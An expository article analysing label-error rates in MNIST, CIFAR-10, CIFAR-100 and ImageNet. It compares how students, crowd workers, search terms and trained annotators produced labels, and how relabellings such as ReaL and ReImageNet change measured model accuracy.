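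Much of the gain may come from selection. An and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on the test set, then combined the best-scoring networks in many ways and reported the best result. When they chose the networks at random, the combinations averaged about 19 errors. Selecting on test accuracy favours networks that happen to match the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Chance also affects the results. The usual 95% margin around 17 errors in 10,000 is about 8 either way, although a paired test, which compares two classifiers on the same digits, can detect smaller differences. A lower error rate is therefore not good evidence that a classifier reads digits better when the rates are below roughly 0.15%.

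### The lost test digits

Yadav and Bottou recovered the missing 50,000 digits by working out how MNIST's creators had processed NIST's images. They wrote a program from the published description, compared its output with the known training images, and used the mismatches to correct their guesses about cropping and centring. In the final version, the largest difference between a rebuilt image and its original was typically one step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They could then test classifiers on digits that no MNIST researcher had used.

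They trained a version of LeNet-5, a small neural network from the 1990s, on the original training set. It misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the lost ones. On rebuilt copies of the official test digits the error rate was 0.81%, so flaws in the reconstruction do not explain the gap. Other classifiers also did worse on the lost digits:

| Classifier | Error on official test set | Error on lost digits |
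|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation. LeNet-5's gap of 0.26 percentage points amounts to 130 extra errors in 50,000 digits. To cause all of them, wrong labels would have to be 0.26 percentage points more common among the lost digits than in the official set, where the audit found that only 0.15% of labels were wrong. But both sets went through the same checks at NIST, and students wrote about half of each.

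The sets differ in which Census employees wrote the other half. Yadav and Bottou found that 48 employees wrote 4,999 of the 10,000 official test digits, and that these very clean digits contributed little to the total error. Several times as many people wrote the lost Census digits. If these 48 wrote more neatly than their colleagues, the official test set is easier than the full set it came from.

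Yadav and Bottou emphasise another possible explanation, that researchers had spent 25 years choosing methods that did well on these particular 10,000 digits. This could account for part of the gap, but it fits less well with the result for nearest neighbours, a method that gives each image the most common label among the most similar training images. The method has little to tune beyond the number of neighbours, yet its gap is almost as large as LeNet-5's. The nearest-neighbour gap alone is small enough to be due to chance. Under either explanation, the gap depends on which digits are in the official test set, and it would remain if every label were correct.

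### Reading digits outside the benchmark

MNIST also leaves out part of the work of reading a form. Each image contains one digit, already cut out and centred, and the digits that NIST's programs failed to separate are mostly missing. A system that reads real forms has to find and separate the digits itself, and it usually has to read whole numbers, the task in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025). If a system misread 0.18% of digits and its errors were independent, about 0.9% of five-digit numbers would contain a mistake. Handwriting can also be much worse than MNIST's. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people can read essentially all of MNIST's digits, but a noticeable fraction of those in an older US Postal Service dataset look unrecognisable.

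In Australian Senate elections, voters number boxes in order of preference. The electoral commission scans the ballots, reads them by machine and has people enter most of them a second time. Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*, cite an error rate of 0.18% for the best MNIST classifiers. They treat this as a lower bound for a computer working alone, and warn that MNIST is well curated, whereas voters do not always keep their digits inside the boxes. A single misread number can invalidate a ballot, and this does more harm to candidates whose supporters list many preferences.

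These voters were not given digits to copy, so there is no printed string to check against, and someone has to produce labels afterwards to estimate the error rate. Officials compared the first six preferences on 1,510 paper ballots with the electronic records and found four errors. Blom and colleagues convert this to about 0.04% of digits. They also asked 15 colleagues to plan their votes, write them down privately and later look for them in the published data. Three of the 15 each found one preference recorded differently, which implies an error rate of about 0.13% per digit, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 0.38%. The private records may not match the ballots exactly, because a colleague may have miscopied a number, as some of NIST's writers did on their forms.

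## Ten classes labelled by students, crowd workers and search keywords

NIST had people check all of MNIST's digits by eye, so MNIST's error rate does not show what a cheaper process would have produced. CIFAR-10 allows that comparison because researchers have obtained labels for its images in several ways. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky paid students to produce the original labels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 crowd votes on each of the 10,000 test images to create CIFAR-10H. Wei and colleagues bought crowd labels for the 50,000 training images to create CIFAR-10N. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) used no labellers and took the labels from the search terms that had found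 the images.

| Source of the label | Images | Share wrong | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, then a second check | 10,000 test | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues, from flagged labels only |
| Students, then a second check | 10,000 test | 0.8% | Guo, from the most common CIFAR-10H vote |
| One CIFAR-10H worker | 10,000 test | about 5% | Wei and colleagues, against the students' labels |
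| One CIFAR-10N worker | 50,000 training | 17% to 18% | Wei and colleagues, against the students' labels |
| Vote of three CIFAR-10N workers | 50,000 training | 9.0% | Wei and colleagues, against the students' labels |
| Search term | 426,500 | about half | Yilmaz and Heckel, estimate |

The comparison between the two crowds is close to a controlled experiment, because Krizhevsky divided the pictures between the training and test sets at random, so neither crowd had harder ones. Both crowds had an easier job than the students in one respect, because they saw only pictures that the students had already accepted. The crowd rates are also calculated as if the students' labels were correct, which probably distorts the rates by less than a percentage point.

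### How the students worked

The pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines had returned for nearly 80,000 words. The search word gave each picture a candidate label, but Yilmaz and Heckel cite an estimate that only 44% of these labels are correct. Each student received one class, checked the pictures found with its name and rejected those that did not show it. A single search term supplied only about 3,000 pictures, so the student also checked the results for narrower terms, such as "frigate" and "ocean liner" for the ship class.

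The main test on the instruction sheet was whether the student would be quite likely to say the class name if asked for a single basic category describing the main object. The sheet excluded drawings and cartoons. It allowed odd camera angles and partly hidden objects, provided that the student might have recognised the object without knowing the class in advance. This rule was meant to prevent mistakes such as seeing a deer in a brown smudge after an hour of looking for deer. But the students did know the class, so they had to imagine judging the image without that knowledge.

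Krizhevsky paid the students by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and his team checked every label. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the published descriptions omit the number of labellers per picture and the rule for settling disagreements, a gap that matters for some theories about Bayesian neural networks.

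The choice of classes also helped. A pickup truck could reasonably count as an automobile or a truck, so Krizhevsky excluded pickups from both. Objects from different classes rarely appear equally prominent in the same image.

### How many of the students' labels are wrong

The 2021 audit counted 54 test labels as errors. Only 18 of these, about 0.2% of the test set, have an obvious replacement, as with a frog labelled "cat". For another 4, a majority saw neither class, and the other 32 had no majority for any answer, so most of the 54 are disputes about unclear thumbnails.

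Unlike the audit, the CIFAR-10H votes cover the whole test set, and Guo reports that the most common vote contradicts the label on 0.8% of pictures, or about 80. Some of these must be errors that the audit missed. Others may be correct labels on pictures that people misread, because the search engines could use the text around a picture as well as the picture itself. If a thumbnail from a page about deer looks more like a horse, the animal is probably a deer. A range of 0.2% to 0.8% seems reasonable for the true error rate, though it is hard to narrow further.

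### The same procedure with a hundred classes

Krizhevsky's team labelled CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 600 pictures each, in the same way as CIFAR-10. But the audit found eleven times as many errors in the CIFAR-100 test set as in CIFAR-10's, and about 18 times as many errors with a clear correction.

The instruction sheet suits CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-100. Most people asked to name a basic category will call a frog a "frog", but they will call a willow a "tree", and CIFAR-100 has five classes of tree. It also separates baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and whale from dolphin, at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. A student who checks search results for "oak" has to know how an oak differs from a maple and be able to see the difference in a thumbnail.

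To create CIFAR-100N, Wei and colleagues had one crowd worker label each training picture in CIFAR-100. The workers' labels differed from the official class for 40.2% of pictures. Workers first chose one of 20 broad groups, such as "fish" or "aquatic mammals", and then a class within it. They chose the wrong group for 25.6% of pictures, so about a third of the errors were confusions within the right group. The interface may have contributed to the other errors, because a worker who thought of dolphins as fish would find no dolphin on the next screen and would have to go back or choose something else.

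For shrews, pine trees and streetcars, the most common answer was a wrong class. If new workers answered the same way, a vote among many of them would make the labels for these classes worse. Wei and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that combining three answers helped less for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which is partly why they paid for only one answer per picture.

The same difficulty affects the audit, because many of its reviewers probably could not tell an oak from a maple, even with examples of both beside the picture. Some of the 5.85% of CIFAR-100 labels counted as errors may therefore be correct.

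### Why one crowd made three times as many errors as the other

The CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N labellers all worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk and chose among the same ten classes, but about 5% of individual CIFAR-10H votes are wrong, compared with 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% of the labels in the three CIFAR-10N sets. Peterson and colleagues were interested in disagreements caused by the pictures themselves, so they tried to exclude careless answers from CIFAR-10H. Wei and colleagues wanted CIFAR-10N to contain ordinary crowd noise for testing training methods, and they accepted work from people who were right less than 60% of the time.

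| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2,571 | 747 |
| Pictures per worker | 200 each | 201 on average, very uneven |
| Practice before starting | Yes | None described |
| Checks on accuracy | An obvious picture after every 20 | None |
| Base pay per picture | 0.75 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Time limit | None | 2 minutes for ten pictures |
| Average time per picture | 4.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

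Speed does not explain the gap, because the CIFAR-10N workers took slightly longer per picture on average. Three quarters of their ten-picture tasks took less than a minute, so the two-minute limit can't have hurried many of them.

Pay is a more plausible cause. At these speeds, the base rates come to about $6 an hour for CIFAR-10H and $2.30 for CIFAR-10N. Wei and colleagues give a CIFAR-10H rate that is ten times too low, which makes their own pay look higher by comparison. CIFAR-10N workers who submitted an above-average number of tasks also shared a bonus, whatever their accuracy.

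Peterson and colleagues used attention checks to exclude workers who got fewer than 75% of the obvious pictures right, but this removed only 14 of the 2,571. Even if those 14 had clicked at random, keeping their votes would have raised the error rate by only about half a percentage point. The checks and the practice round may have mattered more as a deterrent, since people who wanted to click through quickly could find an easier task. In a pilot for CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues saw signs of automated submissions. They blocked only workers whose answers followed a regular pattern, so someone who clicked at random could get through.

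CIFAR-10H's fixed workload also limited the damage any one worker could do, because each supplied only about 0.04% of the votes. In CIFAR-10N, three quarters of the workers labelled 220 pictures or fewer, but some labelled far more, and a careless worker among them could mislabel a noticeable part of the dataset.

The batches of CIFAR-10N suggest that this happened. Wei and colleagues split the pictures at random into ten batches of 5,000, so the batches should be about equally difficult and chance should change their error rates by less than a percentage point. But the average worker's error rate was 13.3% in the fifth batch and 25.1% in the third. The obvious explanation is that different workers labelled them, and Wei and colleagues suspect that the third batch attracted more people who submitted poor work on purpose.

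Even the best batch has more than twice CIFAR-10H's error rate, so a few bad workers cannot explain the whole difference. The pictures' small size on screen may also have contributed. Wei and colleagues describe showing ten pictures per task at 32 by 32 pixels, under a centimetre across on an ordinary monitor, whereas they enlarged the CIFAR-100 pictures to 96 by 96. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each one contributed is unknown. "Crowd labels" is too broad a category to have a typical error rate.

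### What a vote among three workers corrects

CIFAR-10N comes with several versions of its labels. One uses the majority answer of the three workers, or a random one of their answers if all three differ, and 9.03% of its labels are wrong. Another uses a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one, which makes 40.21% of its labels wrong. Researchers use this second version as a hard test for training methods, but ordinary crowd labelling would not produce it.

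Voting roughly halves the error rate, from 17.7% for the average worker to 9.0%. It would do better if workers made their mistakes independently. Let p be the average worker's error rate, 0.177. The probability that at least two of three independent workers are wrong is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.077 + 0.006 = 8.3%

This would be the error rate of the vote if two mistaken workers always chose the same wrong class and so outvoted the third. Suppose instead that wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Two mistaken workers then agree only one time in nine. In the other eight cases all three answers differ, and the random choice among them is wrong two times out of three. The error rate becomes:

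0.077 × (1/9 + 8/9 × 2/3) + 0.006 = 6.0%

The figure for independent workers should lie between 6.0% and 8.3%, because workers tend to confuse similar classes but don't always choose the same wrong one. The measured 9.0% is above this range, so the workers' mistakes must fall on the same pictures more often than they would by chance. The share of pictures with at least one wrong answer also suggests this, since it was only 40.2%, compared with the 44.2% that independent mistakes would have produced.

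The same calculation for the worst and best batches gives a more interesting result:

| | All pictures | Third batch | Fifth batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker's error rate | 17.7% | 25.1% | 13.3% |
| Error rate of the vote if mistakes were independent | 6.0% to 8.3% | 11.5% to 15.7% | 3.5% to 4.9% |
| Measured error rate of the vote | 9.0% | 10.8% | 7.1% |
| Pictures with a wrong answer if mistakes were independent | 44.2% | 58.0% | 34.9% |
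| Measured pictures with a wrong answer | 40.2% | 59.4% | 30.4% |

In the third batch, voting worked slightly better than it would have if the workers' mistakes had been independent. This is probably because no worker could label the same picture twice, so even if one careless person labelled a large part of the batch, two better workers could outvote them. In the fifth batch, whose workers seem to have been more careful, the vote was wrong much more often than it would have been with independent mistakes. Careless mistakes are scattered and mostly cancel out, but careful people tend to make mistakes on the same confusing pictures, and voting corrects few of those.

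Some of this clustering occurs because some classes are harder than others. Workers often confused automobiles with trucks, and chose "automobile" and "horse" too often and "truck" and "deer" too rarely. Even if every picture of a truck were equally likely to be labelled "automobile", mistakes would still be concentrated among the trucks. The vote alone is not enough to distinguish this effect from differences between individual pictures.

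The votes can also reveal errors in the original labels. All three workers gave the same answer on 60.27% of pictures, and all three matched the students' label on 59.79%. On the remaining 0.48%, about 240 pictures, the three workers independently chose the same class, but it differed from the students' label. If mistakes were independent and evenly spread, there would be only three or four such pictures. Many of the 240 probably confused everyone, but 0.48% is close to the audit's error rate for the test set, so the students may have mislabelled a fair number of them. The audit did not cover the training set, and starting a check of it with these pictures would take little work.

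With a 5% error rate and independent mistakes, the most common of the roughly 50 votes per picture in CIFAR-10H would practically never be wrong. It still contradicts the original CIFAR-10 label on 0.8% of pictures. These disagreements must come from mistakes the voters share or from wrong labels, so another 50 votes per picture would change very little.

### Mistakes that depend on the picture

The evidence that crowd errors vary within a class comes mainly from Wei and colleagues, whose clustering test rejected class-conditional noise for CIFAR-10N as a whole. When they tested each class separately, they rejected it at the 5% level for every class except automobile. In CIFAR-100N, they rejected it for only about half of the classes, and they conclude that human noise may be class-conditional for some classes. That conclusion is weak because each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training pictures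 with one crowd label each. Splitting these into five clusters leaves about 100 labels per cluster, too few to detect moderate differences.

An experiment with CIFAR-10H supports the same view. Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict how the votes on a picture would be divided. Some networks learned from each picture's own votes and others from the average votes for its class, which would be just as informative if disagreement depended only on the class. The predictions were scored with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted shares move away from the actual ones. For a ResNet, a widely used type of network, the penalty was 0.35 after learning from individual pictures' votes and 0.44 after learning from class averages. Other types of network showed a similar gap. People evidently disagree about particular pictures, in ways that a network can partly predict from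 the pixels.

Disagreement among labellers is also useful. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the test pictures, once with the ordinary labels and once with the vote shares, so that a picture might count as 70% cat and 30% dog. They then tested the networks on the 50,000 training pictures. Average accuracy was 83.5% with the ordinary labels and 84.5% with the vote shares. On a set of less similar pictures, where zebras counted as horses, for example, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The gains are small, but they appeared for every network and every test set. Researchers also use the votes to judge whether a model's confidence is reasonable.

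Mistakes that depend on the picture do more harm when a network learns from a single label. On CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues counted how often networks became more than 95% confident of a class during training. Networks became this confident on wrongly labelled pictures more readily when the mistakes were human than when they were artificial and drawn from the same transition matrix. This is probably because people mislabel a truck as a car when it looks like one, so the wrong label fits what the network has learned about cars.

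The extra harm from human mistakes depends heavily on the training method. DivideMix is a method that picks out labels that look clean and treats the other pictures as unlabelled. With it, replacing artificial mistakes with human ones lowered accuracy by one percentage point or less, compared with up to 9 for a standard network. DivideMix reached 92.6% accuracy on the hardest version of the labels, almost as high as the standard network with the students' labels. With clean labels it reached 95.4%, so the wrong labels still lowered its accuracy by nearly three points.

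### Training on the search terms alone

Yilmaz and Heckel asked whether the students' labelling had been necessary. They took the pictures in Tiny Images for the search terms that Krizhevsky had used, and used the terms as labels. For testing they used CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images for the same ten classes, and they removed every training picture that matched or closely resembled one in this test set. About half of the remaining 426,500 training pictures have wrong labels. Many of the mislabelled pictures show none of the ten classes, so the noise is largely open-set. For example, the pictures labelled "dog" include a screenshot, a person and a wheel.

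Since networks fit most of the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones, Yilmaz and Heckel stopped training early. One network, ResNet-18, performed best after about 30 passes through the data. By then it matched nearly all the labels in a subset known to be clean and about 65% of the labels overall. If it had fitted all of the correct half, the other 15 percentage points came from wrong labels, so it had learned roughly 30% of the wrong labels despite the early stopping.

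All six types of network did 5 to 8 percentage points better with the search terms than with the students' labels. The best, PyramidNet, reached 94.15% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 87.5% after training on the original 50,000 pictures.

That comparison overstates the advantage of the search terms. Yilmaz and Heckel note that the best existing model trained on the students' labels scores about 93% on CIFAR-10.1, so their own networks probably did not make full use of the clean data. Against that model the advantage shrinks to about one point, which is within the margin of error for 2,000 test pictures. They also report the best accuracy each network reached at any point in training, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

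The keyword training set is also much larger than the curated one. About half of its 426,500 pictures, or 213,000, are correctly labelled, which is more than four times as many as in the curated set. It probably also contains most of the curated pictures, since both sets came from the same searches. The experiment therefore shows that many extra pictures can outweigh a large number of wrong labels. It does not show that label accuracy is unimportant, and someone with only 50,000 pictures to train on would presumably still want the students' labels.

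Yilmaz and Heckel also found that errors from keyword searches did less harm than randomly flipped labels in the same kind of dataset. In CIFAR-10N, real mistakes did more harm than artificial ones, but those real mistakes were very different from search errors. A network trained on a screenshot labelled "dog" learns something useless about screenshots, but this doesn't change the boundary it draws between dogs and cats. A crowd worker who labels a blurry cat "dog" does move that boundary, and other workers' labels are likely to move it in the same direction. The error rate alone could therefore understate how hard it is to learn from a dataset with 18% crowd errors, and overstate it for one with 50% keyword errors.

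Even when search terms supply the training labels, people still have to produce a small set of clean ones. Yilmaz and Heckel recommend monitoring accuracy on that set to decide when to stop training.

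## ImageNet, a crowd-verified benchmark relabelled several times

ImageNet's builders also started from search terms, but they paid crowd workers to check the results. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that a manual check of 1,500 test images found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. Later estimates for the 50,000 validation images, which come from the same pool, range from about 6% to about 20%. These figures differ mostly because the studies asked checkers different questions and counted images with several correct labels differently.

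### One search term, one label

The class list comes from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. The builders typed each class's synonyms into several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the builders also searched with a broader term added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

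Workers then voted on whether each image showed the class it had been found under. At least ten workers judged each image in an initial sample from each class. The builders used these votes to estimate how likely an image was to show its class, given the votes it had received. Voting on each remaining image continued until this estimate reached a fixed threshold.

The students who labelled CIFAR-10 had to reject pictures with two equally prominent objects, but ImageNet's workers were told to select images regardless of clutter or the number of objects, because the builders wanted variety. Suppose a photograph shows a computer, a monitor and a keyboard on a desk. ImageNet has a class for each of these four objects. If a search for "desktop computer" found the photograph, the workers only had to say whether it contained a desktop computer, and they correctly said yes. If a search for "monitor"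 had found it instead, it would have been labelled "monitor". Nobody compared the four objects at any stage. Among the 10,000 validation images that Tsipras and colleagues examined, 1,562 show objects from two classes and 594 from three or more.

The search term also determines an image's label when two classes mean the same thing. *Are we done with ImageNet?* lists "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook", as indistinguishable pairs.

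Asking about one class at a time also let plain mistakes through. Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the original question about several plausible labels for each image. For nearly 40% of images, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. They often accepted several classes, sometimes as many as ten, even when an image seemed to show a single object. Workers who saw the candidate labels together and had to choose among them accepted far fewer. A majority vote for a label is therefore weak evidence if the voters never saw the alternatives.

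The builders' 0.3% error estimate probably has the same weakness. Someone asked whether "quill" is a reasonable label for a picture of feathers may well say yes, and notice the mistake only after learning that "feather boa" is also a class. Chance cannot explain the gap between the 0.3% and later estimates, because finding only 5 errors in 1,500 images would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 0.8%.

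### From 6% to 20%, and back to 9%

The 2021 audit's figure of 5.8% includes only errors among the 5,440 validation images that confident learning had flagged. To find out how many errors the method had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 images, including one unflagged image from each class and one flagged image from each class that had any. The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. At least two experts judged each image. They agreed on 77% and settled the rest together.

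| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images | Whole set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given label right | 58.7% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| Suggested label right instead | 17.7% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Both labels right | 13.1% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Neither label right | 10.6% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

The last column is calculated by giving the flagged images their actual weight of 10.9%. Northcutt and colleagues counted everything below the first row as an error, which comes to 16% of the unflagged images, or 14% of the whole set. Adding the original 6% gives their estimate of "closer to 20%".

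But in the third row the given label is correct. Without those images, 28.3% of the flagged and 6.9% of the unflagged images have a wrong label:

0.109 × 28.3% + 0.891 × 6.9% = 3.1% + 6.1% = 9.2%

So more than half of the 20% disappears. Two thirds of the remaining errors are on images that confident learning had not flagged.

The 9.2% estimate has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. It also depends on whose verdicts are used for the flagged images. Crowd workers judged all 5,440, and their counts, excluding multi-label images, put label errors among the flagged images at 4.6% of the set, compared with 3.1% from the experts' verdicts. Using the workers' figure raises the total to nearly 11%. Their figure is higher mainly because the experts saw only one flagged image per class, which gave less weight to classes with many bad labels.

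### ReaL: candidate labels from models

In 2020, a year before the audit, a team at Google and DeepMind relabelled the whole validation set. *Are we done with ImageNet?* explains that nobody can choose among 1,000 classes at once, so the team used image classifiers to propose candidate labels. Nineteen classifiers together proposed an average of 13 labels per image, but the team found that six of the classifiers were enough. On 256 test images, those six proposed 97% of the labels that five computer-vision experts considered correct, with an average of 7.4 candidates per image.

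For 25,111 images, every model's prediction matched the original label, and the team kept that label without human review. This halved the work but would miss any mistake that all the models had learned from ImageNet's training labels. Five crowd workers judged each of the other 24,889 images, answering yes, no or maybe for each of up to eight candidate labels shown side by side. A statistical model estimated each worker's reliability and used it to combine the answers. For images originally labelled as animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, since expert websites had supplied some of those labels.

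The result, ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and no label for the other 3,163. The original label is among the ReaL labels for 90.02% of the labelled images, so by this standard about 4,670 of the original labels, or 10.0%, are wrong. Counting the unlabelled images as errors too gives 15.7% of the whole set, the rate Guo reports for ReaL. That rate is probably too high, because an image could lack a label simply because the workers were unsure.

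### ReImageNet: trained annotators and repeated revision

Volkov and colleagues, who published ReImageNet in August 2026, thought minimally trained crowd workers were a large part of the problem. They recruited seven people aged 16 to 50 and trained them in-house. None was an expert on the subjects of the finer classes, though the team included dog and car enthusiasts. Each annotator first practised on deliberately difficult classes, and anyone below a quality threshold got feedback and more practice. Later, the researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

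The researchers sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group, so that one person handled easily confused classes together. Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through the images of each class and wrote a working definition. ImageNet's builders had instead started from a dictionary definition and asked workers for images that matched. The images can differ greatly from the official definition. The class "ear", for example, is defined as a spike of grain, but most of its images show corn. The team preferred to rename such classes rather than discard their images.

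For each image, one model suggested boxes around objects, and another listed the 20 classes it ranked as most likely, with example pictures. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions, and could mark an object "not sure" and return to it later. For animals and plants, they consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs.

Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines once, but new problems kept appearing. Annotators asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The researchers added tags for imitations and reflections, and revised class names and definitions. Images finished early did not follow the later rules, so annotators are now going through the set a second time. The researchers expect only minor changes.

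An earlier study also suggests that relabelling once is not enough. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every answer from a few top models that was still marked wrong on a multi-label version of ImageNet. Nearly half of these answers were correct, and the review found correct labels that the earlier relabelling had missed.

### Reconciling the estimates

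In the next table, an original label counts as right if it is one of several correct labels. All figures are shares of the 50,000 validation images, calculated from the published counts.

| | Label wrong, better class found | Label wrong, no better class agreed | Wrong in total | Label right, others right too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 audit, crowd workers | 2.9% | 1.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 2021 expert review | 4.8% | 4.5% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
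| ReaL | 9.3% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| ReImageNet | 8.3% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 30.6% |

ReImageNet found wrong labels on 12% of images. These include the 3.8% of all images in which annotators found no ImageNet class, and another 2.8% that have several correct labels but whose original label is not one of them. In total, 33.3% of images have several correct labels.

The last column varies most. Reviewers in the 2021 audit saw one alternative to the given label, so they could find a second correct class only if the algorithm had suggested it. ReaL's workers judged about seven candidates, and ReImageNet's annotators could mark any class. People find more correct labels when they consider more classes. If a study counts images with several correct labels as errors, as the 20% estimate does, a more thorough search will raise its error rate even though the labels are no worse.

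The audit's 4.6% is too low because nobody checked the unflagged images, and ReaL's 15.7% is probably too high because it includes undecided images. So a reasonable range for plainly wrong labels is roughly 9% to 12%.

It is much less clear which labels those are. ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, according to Guo. If each had rejected its 15.7% or 11.1% of the labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 77%:

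0.843 × 0.889 + 0.157 × 0.111 = 0.77

The actual agreement is closer to this chance level than to 100%. A researcher who removes "the mislabelled images" from ImageNet will therefore remove quite different images depending on which relabelling they use.

The measured error rate also depends on how classes are defined, particularly for wildlife. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) discusses four classes of the weasel family that an expert relabelled. One is "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species. Almost all of its images show domestic ferrets, so the researchers renamed the class "domestic ferret". Under the new name, 47 of the 159 images in their comparison (30%) have a wrong original label. Under the old name, another 40 images of domestic ferrets would also be wrong, raising the rate to 55%. ReImageNet's annotators also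 renamed classes to fit the images, so judging the labels by WordNet's definitions would probably give an error rate above 12%.

Volkov and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their labels. All seven annotators have a European background and may have misjudged objects outside their experience, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Middle East. None are wildlife experts, and even experts find it hard to tell species apart. An error in a class definition affects every image with that class. Annotators still differ in which objects they notice. The project covers only the validation set, and the new definitions may not suit the training images, which differ somewhat.

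### GPT-4o as a second opinion

Before ReImageNet covered the whole validation set, Kisel and colleagues had relabelled 625 of its classes, leaving out most wildlife. They used this smaller set to test whether GPT-4o, a language model released by OpenAI in 2024 that also processes pictures, could find mistakes that trained annotators had made.

The researchers began with the 2,972 images for which the annotators had replaced the original label with one or more others. GPT-4o gave a valid answer that differed from the annotators' on about 1,500 of these, or half. Annotators then looked at the images again, each shown with four unattributed answers in random order: the original label, the annotators' first answer, GPT-4o's answer and another model's answer. The table gives the outcomes for the disputed images, with some rows calculated from the published totals.

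| What annotators did on the second look | One label at first | Several labels at first |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the first answer with GPT-4o's | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept the first answer, added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Annotators accepted or integrated GPT-4o's answer for 52.6% of the disputed images with one label and 49.5% of those with several. For the disputed single-label images, they judged their own first answer entirely wrong about half the time.

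These figures cover only the disputed images, so they don't measure how often the annotators or GPT-4o make mistakes in general. The disputed images make up about 5% of the 31,250 in the study, and all of them come from a difficult group, images whose original label the annotators had already rejected. The study also had no independent answer key. An unsure annotator may accept a plausible suggestion even if it is wrong, and Volkov and colleagues concede that anonymous suggestions can still nudge people.

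The experiment does show that a model can direct people to labels worth rechecking, and ReImageNet's second pass uses suggestions from such models this way. Volkov and colleagues also conclude that a language model alone outperforms crowd workers without substantial training, and that people and models together do better than either. They base this mainly on their annotation experience, not on a controlled comparison of the three. Relying on models alone still looks premature, because Guo found that two vision-language models missed most of the wrong labels a human annotator had identified in the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

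### How the new labels change accuracy

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. A prediction counts as correct under the new labels if it matches any of an image's labels.

| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |
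| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.4 |
| SigLIP | Matches pictures to text | 84.9% | 87.9% | +3.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Matches pictures to text | 85.8% | 88.4% | +2.6 |
| SigLIP 2, larger version | Matches pictures to text | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | Uses ImageNet's training labels | 86.5% | 87.7% | +1.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Uses ImageNet's training labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.2 |
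| EfficientNet-L2 | Uses ImageNet's training labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 | Uses ImageNet's training labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.1 |

The multimodal language models gain 5 to 6 points, and the supervised models, which use ImageNet's training labels, gain at most 1.2. The gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7.

Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring rather than from corrected mistakes. The new labels replace a wrong label on 4,150 images. On another 15,279, the original label is still right but other answers now also count, so a model's score on these images cannot fall. GPT-5.4 is right on 1,831 of the 4,150 corrected images, or 3.8% of all the images scored, so the corrections added at most 3.8 points to its score. At least 1.3 points of its 5.1-point gain must therefore come from images on which the original label was correct and GPT-5.4 named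 something else that was also there. The same calculation gives a minimum of 1.5 points for Gemma 4 and 2.2 for Qwen3-VL.

There is a good case for crediting these answers, but Volkov and colleagues point out that doing so makes the new scores incomparable with older ones. They therefore also report accuracy on the 31,448 images with exactly one label. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% on these images and EVA-02 scores 91.5%, so lenient scoring does not explain the gap between them.

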